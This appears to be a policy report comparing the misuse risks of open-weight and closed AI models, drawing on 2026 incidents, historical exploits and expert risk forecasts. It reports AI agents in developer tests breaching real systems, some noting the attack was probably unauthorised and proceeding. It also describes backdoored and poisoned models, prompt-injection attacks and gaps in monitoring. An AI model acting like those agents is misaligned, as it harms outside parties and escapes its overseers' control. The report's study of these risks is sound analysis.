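Estimates of marginal risk usually start with an attacker and count attempts. They would have missed this incident because the attack came from an ordinary test, not a malicious person. OpenAI later found that the instructions and software surrounding the public ChatGPT could reduce the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during this test more than a hundredfold. Customers were therefore using a much safer version than the company's own researchers were. OpenAI also expects many models from other developers, including open ones that people can run without such protections, to reach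 comparable abilities soon.

### Other incidents and OpenAI's pauses

Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 of its hacking tests and disclosed on July 30 that some of its models had also gained unauthorised access to real systems, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software, that Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company's website in four separate tests, and that a research model attacked other outside systems. Anthropic notified those affected.

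In these cases, Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, so they had reason to think they were attacking practice targets. OpenAI's agents, by contrast, sometimes recorded in their reasoning that the attack was probably unauthorised and went ahead anyway. Accidents like Anthropic's should be easier to prevent, because preventing them doesn't require changing the model. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that a later review of other internal tests found more configuration mistakes that models had made use of, but none that led to the compromise of an outside system.

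Meta has reported a similar case. OpenAI then disclosed in September that agents had exceeded their instructions on US government websites during the summer. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) describes agents that found access keys for Department of Education data but collected only public information. Other agents found public material from the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial markets regulator, and reposted it elsewhere.

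The known harm from all these incidents is modest, mainly exposed data, stolen credentials and repair costs. But developers run so many tests that even rare failures will recur. If one test in 100,000 led to an attack on a real system, a million tests would lead to about ten such attacks.

OpenAI responded to the Hugging Face breach by pausing part of its training for two weeks. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It paused training of its latest models again in September and later reported that this pause ended on October 1. Both companies also began releasing some models to selected partners first, but neither stopped development, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). A pause gives a company time to repair its systems, but competitors don't have to pause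 too, so a long pause by one developer could also shrink the lead closed models have over open-weight ones.

### An open-weight model in Hugging Face's defence

Hugging Face had more than 17,000 recorded events to analyse after the attack. Its staff first sent them to leading closed models, but the providers' filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands and the filters could not distinguish investigators from attackers. Hugging Face then ran the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on its own computers and finished in hours what it thought would normally take days. Using its own computers also kept the stolen credentials in the records from reaching another company.

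Government testers had found that this same model would help with exploits. Its lack of restrictions is dangerous when a criminal uses it, but in this incident the attacker was a closed model with reduced safeguards, and a closed model's safeguards blocked the defender. Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, called the incident the strongest case yet that unequal access to models hurts defenders. Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) also discussed the American company's reliance on a Chinese model.

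One case can't show how often defenders face this problem. Hugging Face wrote that the episode was not an argument against safeguards on closed models, and recommended that organisations prepare for emergencies by choosing and testing a model they can run themselves. Developers of closed models can also give verified defenders fewer restrictions, and OpenAI added Hugging Face to such a programme afterwards. A small hospital or water utility would need to be approved before an attack, and might not know to apply.

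### Weaknesses in cryptography

Cryptography is the mathematics that keeps online data private and confirms who sent it. In 2026, closed models began finding cryptographic weaknesses, and no one had yet reported an open-weight model doing the same.

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes two results from Claude Mythos Preview. One was an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed message-signing method designed to withstand quantum computers. The other was a better attack on a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither affected systems in use. Cryptography Engineering (2026), a specialist blog, explained that outsiders can easily check the HAWK attack by running the code against a weaker version of the scheme, while checking the AES result takes careful work by experts.

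In a more serious disclosure on December 5, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly stated that researchers at each company, working separately with unreleased models, had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies see no immediate threat to the public. The newest standards, which should also resist quantum computers, use different mathematics and do not share the weaknesses. Both companies had told the US government and moved up the replacement of their own older cryptography, previously several years away, to the first half of 2027.

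The NSA had already called on December 2 for a faster move to the new quantum-resistant encryption standards, citing private disclosures from AI companies. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that eight large technology companies supported the call. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) notes that officials also saw no immediate threat. Cryptocurrency prices still fell sharply that week, and the mixed messages made it hard for security experts to judge how serious the problem was.

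The government's response makes it very likely that the weaknesses are real, but the public evidence about their severity is much weaker. Outsiders can test the HAWK attack, but only a small group can test these weaknesses, because the companies have not published their methods or said exactly when they made the discoveries.

The disclosures are also good evidence that the most dangerous abilities appear first in closed models. This gives defenders a head start, but probably a short one, since two companies found weaknesses independently. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) estimate that open-weight models are 3 to 12 months behind closed ones, depending on the ability. If that range holds for cryptography and the discoveries date from October 2026, an open-weight model could make the same discoveries between January and October 2027. Anthropic and OpenAI will probably have replaced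 their cryptography by the middle of that period, but organisations with fewer staff and older equipment may take years.

Replacing the cryptography also cannot protect everything already sent. If the weaknesses affect encryption, a state that records traffic today could read it later.

### Control by a few firms or a government

Keeping such discoveries secret gives power to those who know about them. In this case, at least two companies and the US government knew of weaknesses in systems used worldwide. The joint statement mentions no report to any other government. The companies consulted US officials on what to disclose and when. The NSA protects American systems and spies on foreign ones, so it could use the same knowledge for both. There is no public evidence that the agency has used it for spying.

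The company with the best model decides who can use it for defence, as Hugging Face discovered. In August, OpenAI, Anthropic and more than 100 other companies warned that hospitals, water plants and other organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). The group included the companies that control access to the strongest defensive models, and some of its members sell the products that organisations would buy in response.

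Worse abuses are possible. A government with exclusive access to a model could use it to spy on its opponents or break into their computers, and a company could use one to gain an advantage over competitors or regulators. None of the disclosures reports anything like this. They show that a few organisations have unusual power, but provide little evidence of how likely any of them is to abuse it. Abuse by the organisation itself would also be hard to discover, because it would control the records.

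Casper and colleagues list decentralising power as one of the main benefits of open-weight models. Downloadable weights weaken a company's control over access, but only to capabilities that the best open-weight model also has. Outsiders would still not have had the unreleased models that found the cryptographic weaknesses. Concentrated control also had a benefit in this case, because two companies could agree to withhold a discovery while defenders prepared, which thousands of independent users could not have done.

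### How much withdrawing access helps

Supporters of closed models argue that a developer can withdraw a dangerous one, and OpenAI has done so at least twice. In April 2025, it returned ChatGPT to an earlier version of GPT-4o after outside tests found that an update flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI switched off the research model, encrypted it and barred researchers from using it.

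OpenAI withdrew the models too late to prevent the breach, though. The agents first ran code on Hugging Face's servers on July 11, and OpenAI did not begin stopping the tests until July 19. During those eight days, only OpenAI could switch off the models, and it did not know what they were doing. Monitoring a closed model protects people only where the developer uses it, and OpenAI's monitoring of its models' reasoning did not cover these tests. The company estimates that its current system would have raised an alarm more than a day before the breach.

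Switching off a model also does not remove stolen weights, trained copies, or discoveries that someone has written down. The cryptographic weaknesses would therefore remain dangerous even if Anthropic and OpenAI deleted the models that found them.

Closed models therefore have an advantage against misuse by outsiders, especially when the developer monitors them well, but much less of one against accidents and abuse inside the company. Releasing the weights would not solve those problems. An open-weight developer also has to train and test its models before release, so it can have the same accidents. Releasing the weights would end the risk of theft, but only by making them available to everyone, including would-be thieves.

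### What voluntary disclosure leaves out

A company can report only the incidents it has found, so a developer that doesn't search for them may honestly report none. Anthropic found its incidents by searching a very large number of records. Outsiders sometimes report incidents that the company involved has not confirmed. Transluce, which evaluates AI systems, reported that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack a Department of Education website. When Condon wrote, OpenAI had not confirmed this.

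The first account may also omit important facts. In July, OpenAI described the breach within days of connecting it to its models, but the public learned only in late August that staff had seen warning signs in May. Some of this delay reflects the time a proper investigation takes. But companies have commercial reasons to be selective, and both OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public in September. They benefited from appearing careful, and reports of extraordinary abilities can attract investors as well as alarm them.

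The largest omission from company disclosures is probably what unreleased models can do. Estimates of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones, such as AISI's for hacking, cover only models that outsiders can test. They would leave out the model behind most of the Hugging Face breach, which was never meant for release. The lag behind the best models inside closed laboratories is therefore likely to be longer than the published figures, and only the companies can calculate how much longer.

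## Comparison with ordinary software and published information

Attackers had free hacking tools, leaked government exploits and a large scientific literature long before they had language models. Releasing a model's weights adds risk only where the model offers something these do not. Some of the older technology also could not be recalled once public, so its history suggests what can follow an irreversible release.

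### Tools that defenders and attackers share

Metasploit is a free, open-source collection of exploits and programs for controlling a computer after a break-in. Cobalt Strike also controls computers after a break-in, but its owner, Fortra, sells it under licence. Companies attack their own networks with both tools to find weak points before criminals do. Dark Reading's *Cobalt Strike Becomes a Preferred Hacking Tool by Cybercrime, APT Groups* (2021) describes security teams that need Metasploit for this work but fear that criminals will use it against them.

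Both criminals and states use these tools. In Dark Reading's *Cobalt Strike & Metasploit Tools Were Attacker Favorites in 2020*, an analyst explained that the tools let unskilled attackers run operations, while skilled attackers save development work and become harder to tell apart from other users. A popular open-weight model could help both groups in the same ways.

Despite Fortra's licence, criminals share altered copies of older versions of Cobalt Strike. Attackers used one such copy against Ireland's health service in 2021 and, according to Microsoft, took over more than 80% of its computer system before demanding a ransom. Criminals therefore have the licensed tool as well as the free one. They could also obtain a closed model if its weights leaked.

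Later efforts against the illegal copies had some success. In March 2023, a US court allowed Microsoft, Fortra and a health-sector security body to act against the servers attackers were using. The number of unauthorised copies in use fell by 80% in two years, according to Fortra's own figures, reported in The Record's *Malicious use of Cobalt Strike down 80% after crackdown, Fortra says*. Cobalt Strike still accounted for about half of detections of such tools in 2025, according to Recorded Future's *2025 Year in Review*, although its share had declined.

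The crackdown worked without deleting the copies on criminals' computers, because Cobalt Strike needs a server that communicates with the victims' machines, and investigators can find that server and have it shut down. A model running privately needs no contact with the targets, so police would have no comparable way to make it harder to use, though they could still act against other parts of an attack.

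### Attacks after exploit code becomes public

Security researchers often publish exploit code to prove that a flaw is real. Litvak (2020), in *VB2020*, summarised the long dispute over this practice. Critics say it gives attackers tools they would otherwise have to pay to develop, while supporters value it for training and testing defenders. Litvak found very little evidence for either view.

The largest study of the question, Kenna Security's *Prioritization to Prediction Volume 7* (2021), supports the critics. It covers almost 60,000 software flaws published between 2017 and 2020. Exploit code existed for 6.5% of them, attackers exploited 3.7%, and 1.3% fell into both groups. Attackers therefore exploited about 20% of the flaws with public code and 2.6% of the others.

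Among the flaws that attackers exploited, those with public exploit code had nearly 15 times as much attack activity and affected six times as many organisations as those without it. The code probably did not cause all of this difference, because researchers and attackers both prefer flaws in widely used software, and some exploit code is published only after attacks have begun.

When exploit code came out before the fix, attacks happened an average of 98 days earlier than when the fix came first. The exact number means little, because Kenna Security found that it grows with the length of the period studied. Early publication did not appear to speed up repairs, which took an average of 63 days, compared with 53 when the fix came first. Kenna sells software for deciding which flaws to fix, but an outside research firm did the analysis.

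Most software flaws never cause widespread harm. According to *Prioritization to Prediction v6*, an earlier volume in the series, attackers exploited 473 of the more than 18,000 flaws published in 2019, and used only 6% of those 473 against more than one organisation in a hundred. The number of flaws a model finds is therefore a poor guide to the number of attacks that will follow.

Defenders can also use published exploits, for example to write rules that recognise an attack in a computer's logs. *Set an Exploit to Catch an Exploit* (2026) examined 33 flaws that had both a public exploit and a detection rule, and found that the exploit had typically been available for 22 days before the first rule. Until someone writes a rule, the exploit is more useful to attackers. The researchers built a tool that turns exploits into rules automatically, which could shorten the delay.

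All these studies depend on uncertain dates. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2026), in *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?*, collected public records on 3,758 flaws with evidence of exploitation and found a dated fix for only 15.7%. In their first attempt, 40% of their attack dates were actually the dates when someone published exploit code. This kind of mistake could make publication and attack seem to coincide.

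### EternalBlue, WannaCry and NotPetya

The closest precedent for an irreversible release is EternalBlue, an exploit for Microsoft Windows that the NSA developed and kept secret for about five years. It let an attacker run programs on a Windows computer over a network. Engadget's *Microsoft says it already patched 'Shadow Brokers' NSA leaks* (2017) reported that Microsoft fixed the flaw on March 14, 2017. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the exploit on April 14, after Microsoft had apparently received a warning.

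WannaCry, ransomware that used EternalBlue to spread by itself, appeared on May 12, four weeks after the leak and 59 days after the fix. It affected more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries. The US government later blamed North Korea.

WannaCry did not specifically target Britain's National Health Service (NHS), but the National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017) found that the attack disrupted at least 80 of England's 236 NHS trusts, the bodies that run hospitals and other services. It locked computers at 34 of them, and the other 46 had problems for other reasons, such as switching off their own systems as a precaution. The NHS cancelled an estimated 19,000 appointments, and five hospitals had to send emergency patients elsewhere. The damage would have been worse if a researcher had not activated a "kill switch" in the program that evening.

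Every NHS organisation that WannaCry infected had computers that lacked the fix or ran a version of Windows too old for normal support. Most of the infected machines ran Windows 7, which Microsoft still supported, so the fix was available. NHS Digital, the service's technology body, had sent warnings in March and April. The National Audit Office noted that properly managed firewalls would have protected even the unpatched machines.

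NotPetya followed on June 27. Its makers hid it in updates to M.E.Doc, tax software that about 80% of Ukrainian businesses used. The US and British governments identified the makers as Russian. Fortune (2018) reported that Russia denied responsibility and pointed out that the attack had also infected Russian computers. NotPetya looked like ransomware, but its victims could not recover their data by paying.

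Microsoft's fix for EternalBlue gave only partial protection against NotPetya, which also used Mimikatz, a tool that a French programmer had written to show that Windows did not store passwords safely. NotPetya could enter an unpatched machine through EternalBlue, collect passwords with Mimikatz, and use them to log in to patched machines on the same network. If each of a company's 300 computers has an independent 1% chance of lacking the fix, the chance that at least one lacks it is about 95%.

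The shipping company Maersk lost the use of terminals at 17 of its 76 ports and had to reinstall 45,000 computers. It recovered a vital part of its network only because a power cut in Ghana had disconnected one server before NotPetya could reach it (Steinberg, Stepan and Neary, 2021, *NotPetya*). The pharmaceutical company Merck could not fill some orders for vaccines.

NotPetya also caused losses at firms it did not infect. *Pirates without Borders* (Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva, 2020) counts about $1.8 billion in costs reported by eight large companies and estimates that their customers lost another $7.3 billion. The White House put the total damage at $10 billion. WannaCry may have cost up to $4 billion, according to a modelled estimate. Its attackers had collected only about $140,000 in ransom by August, according to IT Pro's *What is WannaCry?*, so an attacker's profit can be a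 very poor measure of the harm.

The leak can't account for all of these losses. NotPetya's makers had already broken into M.E.Doc's developer, and Mimikatz would have let them spread to some machines without EternalBlue. But the leak gave two groups, working for different states, a powerful exploit that neither had to develop. The leak also shows that keeping a dangerous capability secret helps only until someone steals it.

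SC Magazine reported that attempted attacks with the EternalBlue exploit reached a record in early 2019, two years after the release of a fix for the flaw it uses. In 2022, a writer at the SANS Internet Storm Center estimated that thousands of systems connected to the internet still had the flaw.

Defenders can no longer count on the 59 days they had before WannaCry. According to Mandiant figures cited by ProjectDiscovery, both security companies, the average time between a flaw's disclosure and its first known exploitation fell from 63 days in 2018–19 to about minus seven in 2025. The average is negative because attackers exploited many flaws before anyone disclosed them. Much of the fall came before AI models could write serious exploits, since the average was already down to five days in 2023.

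### Hidden tampering in software and in weights

An organisation can also be harmed by software or a model that it downloads for its own use. In March 2024, the Microsoft engineer Andres Freund noticed that remote logins on a test computer were taking half a second longer than usual. He traced the delay to a backdoor (a hidden way in) in XZ Utils, a free compression program included in most versions of Linux. Someone using the name Jia Tan had contributed to the project for more than two years and become one of the people in charge. The backdoor had reached mainly test versions of Linux, and their suppliers removed it within days.

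Open source code makes tampering easier to investigate, but somebody still has to examine it. Once Freund knew where to look, other experts could read the code, work out what it did and return to an earlier version. But part of the malicious program was hidden in files that people do not normally read.

An attacker can tamper with a model by planting misleading text where a developer will collect it for training, or by altering the finished weights and republishing them. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic, AISI and the Alan Turing Institute found that about 250 planted documents were enough to give a model a hidden trigger, whether the model had 600 million or 13 billion parameters. Because larger models did not require more documents, poisoning them may be easier than people had assumed. But the trigger only made the models produce nonsense, and the study did not establish whether so few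 documents could train a model to do something more harmful.

Planted text can affect closed models too, but altering and republishing weights is mainly a problem for open-weight ones. *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (Markovic, 2026) describes an experiment in which ProjectDiscovery cheaply altered a small open-weight model. When the model was working as a programming assistant and its trigger appeared, it disclosed the project's passwords and keys. In a separate study, Pillar Security and Fujitsu planted a lasting backdoor by making small changes to a type of memory built into some newer models.

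These were demonstrations, and confirmed attacks through altered weights are hard to find. That is only mildly reassuring, because ProjectDiscovery's researchers thought almost no security product in use today would notice a backdoor like theirs. Criminals have uploaded model files that contain ordinary malicious code. Conventional scanners can often detect such code, but they cannot recognise harmful behaviour that a model learned in training.

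American and allied security agencies advised in 2024 that organisations inspect imported models in a separate, secure environment before using them. In October 2026, Microsoft and NVIDIA recommended checking a model's origin before testing its behaviour. They warned that testing cannot establish where a file came from, and suggested using a digital signature, which shows that a file is identical to the one its publisher released.

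A valid signature on model weights rules out tampering by whoever copied the file, but not by an employee of the developer or by someone who planted text in the training data. A signature check would not have exposed the backdoor in XZ Utils either, because Jia Tan, who added it, was an authorised publisher.

### What this means for a hospital or a water utility

An altered model can do little damage if it only summarises documents for a person who checks the summaries. The danger grows when the model acts as an agent with access to passwords, patient records or equipment. A hospital could reduce the risk by running the model on a separate part of its network, with access only to the records it needs for a task and no way to send data outside. A utility could let the model read pump measurements but not change the pumps' settings. These precautions also limit the harm from ordinary mistakes,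 which are probably much more common than sabotage.

Outsiders may also give an unaltered model instructions, for example by hiding them in an email it reads. CAISI tried 31 published attacks of this kind on GLM-5.2, and none succeeded. But when CAISI developed attacks specifically for GLM-5.2, they succeeded sooner than attacks on American closed models. An attacker who knows which open-weight model a hospital uses can download the same model and practise attacks on it in private for as long as necessary.

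Microsoft and NVIDIA point out that the organisation may also have to provide its own filters and monitoring. A large hospital group can employ people to do this. A small utility may have only one technician. It might be safer paying a company to run the model, even though that means sending its data outside the organisation. It would then depend on the company's checks, as Ukrainian businesses depended on M.E.Doc's developer.

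### Search engines, textbooks and research papers

A search engine finds documents and leaves the user to judge and combine them. A textbook explains a subject in order but cannot answer a question its author did not foresee, and research papers usually assume the reader already knows the standard techniques. A language model learns most of its facts from the same texts and mainly adds explanation. It can answer one person's question, put the answer in simpler words and suggest why an attempt failed. In the 2025 laboratory trial, this help gave beginners at most a modest advantage over using the internet, though newer models make fewer mistakes.

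History also suggests that information is often not the main obstacle. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money, trained scientists and access to the published literature in the early 1990s. Its attempts to use biological weapons failed, and it turned to a chemical weapon, killing more than a dozen people in Tokyo in 1995. A model that could find the mistakes in such a group's work would add more to the danger than one that only repeated the literature.

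Scientists have also had to decide whether to publish information they could not take back. In late 2011, an American advisory board asked two teams to leave details out of papers on how bird flu could become able to spread between mammals. The board supported publishing revised versions the following spring, and journals published both papers that year. There is no public evidence that anyone has used them to cause harm. But only a specialist could have made much use of the papers alone, whereas a model can explain them to people with less training.

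A search company keeps records that police can request, and it can remove pages from its results. Someone who reads a book at home leaves no such record. An open-weight model is like the book in this respect, and a closed model is like the search engine, except that the company running the model also refuses to answer some questions.

The baseline is also changing. Search engines now often show an AI-written answer above the links, so fewer people each year use the internet without AI. A study that compares a language model with web search in 2026 may therefore be comparing two language models.

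### Where the comparison with software fails

A programmer can read source code and follow what it will do in a given case, but nobody can read a model's weights and list what information they contain or what the model will do. Although researchers can trace some behaviour to particular parts of a model, they mostly learn what it does by testing, which can miss an ability or a trigger that nobody thought to look for. A developer may therefore discover a dangerous ability only after publishing the weights, whereas a developer who publishes an exploit knows fairly well what it does.

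The developer also cannot repair downloaded copies remotely. This is partly true of ordinary software. WannaCry's victims, for example, had not installed Microsoft's Windows fix for EternalBlue. But the fix would have protected them, and many software makers now install updates automatically. Someone who wants to misuse a model has no reason to replace it with a safer version, so releasing one does not protect the people older copies might harm.

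The most important difference is that a model can write new exploits, as GLM-5.3 did for six versions of Firefox. A published exploit becomes less useful as people install the fix. If a flaw affects a million computers and owners patch half of the vulnerable ones each month, fewer than 1,000 are still vulnerable after ten months. But if a model writes an exploit every month for a new flaw that affects as many computers, an attacker has at least a million vulnerable computers to target each month.

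That example assumes attackers use the ability and flaws remain easy to find. So far, attackers seem to have used AI mostly to improve familiar methods. Recorded Future (2026) found that in the first half of the year, attackers were adding AI to existing malware and ways of breaking in, rather than running fully autonomous attacks. Several of the most common malicious programs were the same as a year earlier.

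Defenders can use the same ability to reduce the number of flaws available to attackers. In *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, Mosk (2026) studied the large American companies and organisations that received early access to Claude Mythos Preview. These organisations more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, relative to Chinese and Russian technology firms without access, and fixed reported flaws as quickly as before. The share of their disclosed flaws that attackers exploited within a month fell by about two thirds.

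That share fell partly because more flaws were disclosed, while the number that attackers exploited did not change. Mosk therefore found no evidence that publishing more flaws helped attackers, but also did not show that successful attacks became rarer. Anthropic chose which organisations got access, and the Chinese companies in the comparison follow different disclosure rules. Attackers without special access could not use Mythos Preview during this period, so the results may not apply to an open-weight model that attackers and defenders get on the same day.

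## Expert forecasts and numerical risk estimates

There has never been an AI-assisted epidemic, so researchers ask people to estimate the chance of one instead of calculating it from past cases. They can ask directly how likely the event is, or split it into stages, ask how likely each one is, and multiply the answers.

### Forecasts of a human-caused epidemic

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a 2025 survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting tournaments. Of the experts, 78% had doctorates and 59% reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology.

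The institute asked for the probability that people would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 in 2028. The median expert said 0.3%. The institute then asked how the answer would change in thirteen scenarios, each assuming that AI had reached a particular level of ability. If AI could match the best of several teams of virologists at working out why experiments had failed, the experts' median rose to 1.5%. The superforecasters gave similar answers.

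The chance of at least one such epidemic in ten years is about 3% if the annual risk is 0.3%, and about 14% if it is 1.5%. Since each epidemic would kill at least 100,000 people, the increase from 0.3% to 1.5% adds at least 1,200 expected deaths a year.

In the survey, the median expert put the risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of all non-experts to make influenza virus. The estimate fell to 0.4% if leading models had to stay closed, their developers protected them against attempts to get round refusals, and companies that make DNA to order had to check their customers and orders. The 0.4% is for all these measures together, so it does not show how much keeping the weights closed would reduce the risk by itself. Checks on DNA orders would also hinder someone who used an open-weight model.

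Most participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030, but tests with SecureBio showed that OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025. The experts' forecast for 2028, taken literally, should then have risen to 1.5%. But when the institute later surveyed 77 experts and superforecasters about the laboratory trial of novices, their median forecast was still 0.3%, even though the new question also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage. Differences between the two groups may explain part of this. Participants in the first survey may also have imagined that a model able to pass the virology test would be better than o3 at everything else.

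| Survey | What participants assumed | Median chance in 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 survey, experts | No particular AI ability | 0.3% |
| 2025 survey, experts | AI matches the best team of virologists | 1.5% |
| 2025 survey, experts | AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| 2025 survey, experts | The same, with closed models, stronger safeguards and DNA checks | 0.4% |
| Survey on the laboratory trial | No particular result | 0.3% |
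| Survey on the laboratory trial | In a new trial, 25% of novices succeed with AI and 5% without | 0.7% |
| Survey on the laboratory trial | In a new trial, half of novices succeed | 1.3% |

The Forecasting Research Institute questioned 65 of the 77 again after they learned that AI gave novices no clear advantage in the trial. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it, and the median fell to 0.2%. The 15 people who had predicted the trial's result most accurately gave lower estimates both before learning it (0.18%) and after (0.10%). All these figures include laboratory accidents as well as deliberate releases.

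### How SaferAI turns test scores into losses

SaferAI, a non-profit that studies AI risk, built the nine models of cyberattacks in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. The attackers range from an amateur with a budget of up to $1,000 to a leading state's intelligence service. Two models cover infrastructure sabotage, one at a small facility and one at a large one.

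Each model multiplies the number of attackers by the number of attempts each one makes, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from a success. To estimate the chance of success, SaferAI divides the attack into steps, such as getting into a network, gaining administrator rights and moving to other machines, and multiplies the chances of all the steps. The steps come from MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' methods.

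SaferAI first estimates these figures for attackers without useful AI, from past incidents and published statistics. For attackers with AI, it uses two tests of 40 tasks each. Cybench consists of hacking-competition puzzles, and BountyBench uses real flaws that researchers had reported for a reward. No formula links a test score to a real attack, so SaferAI asks experts. A typical question is how likely a given attacker is to complete a given step with a model that can solve every task up to a certain difficulty.

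The experts give a best guess, a highest and lowest plausible value, and their confidence in that range. SaferAI turns each answer into a spread of possible values. A computer then picks one value for each part of the attack, multiplies these values together, and repeats this many times to produce a range of yearly losses.

SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. They gave estimates for only one scenario, ransomware against small firms, and the process took eight weeks and cost $10,000. For the other eight scenarios, SaferAI had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer as five imaginary experts.

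With the best AI of late 2025, expected losses rose in seven of the nine scenarios, most of all for phishing by amateurs. They would rise further if AI could reliably solve every task in both tests. Expected losses fell in the other two scenarios, ransomware against large firms and espionage by leading states. SaferAI thinks they fell partly because the simulated experts expected AI tools to hinder skilled attackers, and partly because those experts gave narrower ranges than the original estimates. The fall is therefore poor evidence that AI makes state espionage less dangerous.

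The estimates varied very widely. In the scenario that both groups estimated, the human experts expected a much larger increase in losses than the simulated experts did, in some cases more than ten times as large. A few very high values pulled the humans' average above the middle half of their estimates. If people would have given higher figures for the other scenarios too, SaferAI's estimates for those are too low. SaferAI calls the results illustrative and advises against basing decisions on the exact numbers.

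These risk models also do not measure the marginal risk of releasing weights. SaferAI assumed that attackers have full use of an AI model's abilities, whether they bypass a closed model's safeguards or alter an open-weight one. Comparing the two would require an estimate of how likely attackers are to bypass the safeguards. For example, if only 40% of attackers could do so and the rest gained nothing from the closed model, publishing the weights would account for 60% of the loss added by the AI model.

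In *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, SaferAI compares its work with the first numerical study of nuclear reactor safety, from 1975. That study found that seemingly minor faults contributed more to the danger than the catastrophic failures regulators worried about. The US regulator partly rejected the study in 1979, the same year that such faults led to the Three Mile Island accident.

One reader replied that experts would give better answers if SaferAI asked them directly for the total damage, partly because the number of attacks could jump suddenly. The nuclear comparison is also too favorable to SaferAI, because engineers can measure how often a valve fails, while attackers adapt and hide their failures. SaferAI has not yet checked its models against real incidents.

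### Computer worms and the power grid

Halstead and Righetti (2026), in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, study programs like WannaCry that spread by themselves and destroy or lock data. They estimate that WannaCry cost about $1 billion and NotPetya about $10 billion, and that worst-case versions could have cost around $100 billion. The hardest part of building such a worm is what they call an elite exploit, which takes control of widely used software without any action by the victim.

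Halstead and Righetti surveyed cybersecurity experts and superforecasters between July 2025 and January 2026, with 17 to 21 people in each round. They asked participants to assume that an open-weight model without safeguards enabled a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to develop an elite exploit within three months. Under that assumption, the median estimate of the chance that a worm would cause at least $10 billion in damage in 2026 roughly tripled. Expected losses from all such worms that year rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars. Halstead and Righetti also built a step-by-step model that counted only the first major worm, which gave an increase in expected losses of about $1 billion to $10 billion a year.

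The median participants expected a closed model with safeguards to carry less risk, and expected some benefit from giving approved defenders a four-month head start before publishing the weights. Participants disagreed widely about the size of both effects, and several doubted that four months was long enough. Four months is the low end of the lag AISI measured for hacking, so defenders with access to the best closed models may already get about that much time.

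The median expert expected AI to first help hackers this much in 2031, and the median superforecaster in 2029. Halstead and Righetti consider both dates conservative now that Claude Mythos Preview exists. They could not rule out that an open-weight model as capable as Mythos Preview would meet their definition. GLM-5.3 was almost as good as Mythos Preview at writing exploits, but its attack on Firefox was not an elite exploit as they define the term, because the victim had to visit a web page.

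GovAI's *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?* considers attacks that cause $10 billion and $100 billion of damage. Leading states may already be capable of the larger attack, but fear of retaliation seems to restrain them outside wartime, so it is unclear how better AI would change the risk from them. AI that enabled less skilled attackers to do $100 billion of damage would probably create worse dangers elsewhere. GovAI concludes that the $10 billion attack, which appears easier, may be a better guide to when developers should add safeguards.

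### The lack of estimates for elections

No comparable estimate appears to exist for elections. SaferAI designed its method to cover manipulation as well, but chose weapons of mass destruction as its next subject after hacking.

An analyst could make a rough first estimate of how likely a covert operation is to change an election's winner. The hypothetical operation moved the margin by 0.08 percentage points by getting 2,000 people to switch candidates. If the result without the operation was equally likely to fall anywhere between a ten-point win for one candidate and a ten-point win for the other, the operation would change the winner in 0.4% of elections.

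Severity is even harder to estimate than likelihood. Analysts can count deaths and repair costs, but they have no agreed way to quantify the harm from a wrongly decided election or a loss of trust. They therefore cannot yet multiply likelihood by harm to compare election interference with an epidemic or a computer worm.

### GLM-5.3 and the warnings of April 2026

In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) collects predictions that people made when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic warned on April 7 that similar abilities would soon spread, perhaps to people who would not use them safely, and that the consequences "could be severe". The podcast host Rob Wiblin said it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states got hold of the model. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz expected "chaos". In *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity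 Risk*, Chmura (2026) predicted more specifically that over the following months attackers would exploit more flaws that were known but unpatched.

Anthropic was right that the abilities would spread. Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights in late August, less than five months after the announcement. Others had also expected this. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, read a June warning from the cybersecurity agencies of the United States and four allies as a sign that they no longer believed anyone could keep such abilities from attackers.

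The consequences are harder to judge. In April, the AI newsletter writer Lambert accepted in *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* that the danger to computer systems was more tangible than earlier fears about open-weight models. But in early October he saw little public evidence that GLM-5.3 had changed much in its first month. He argued that even if Mythos Preview's weights had leaked in April, the world would have been "more or less fine", with more attacks but no sudden change in the level of risk.

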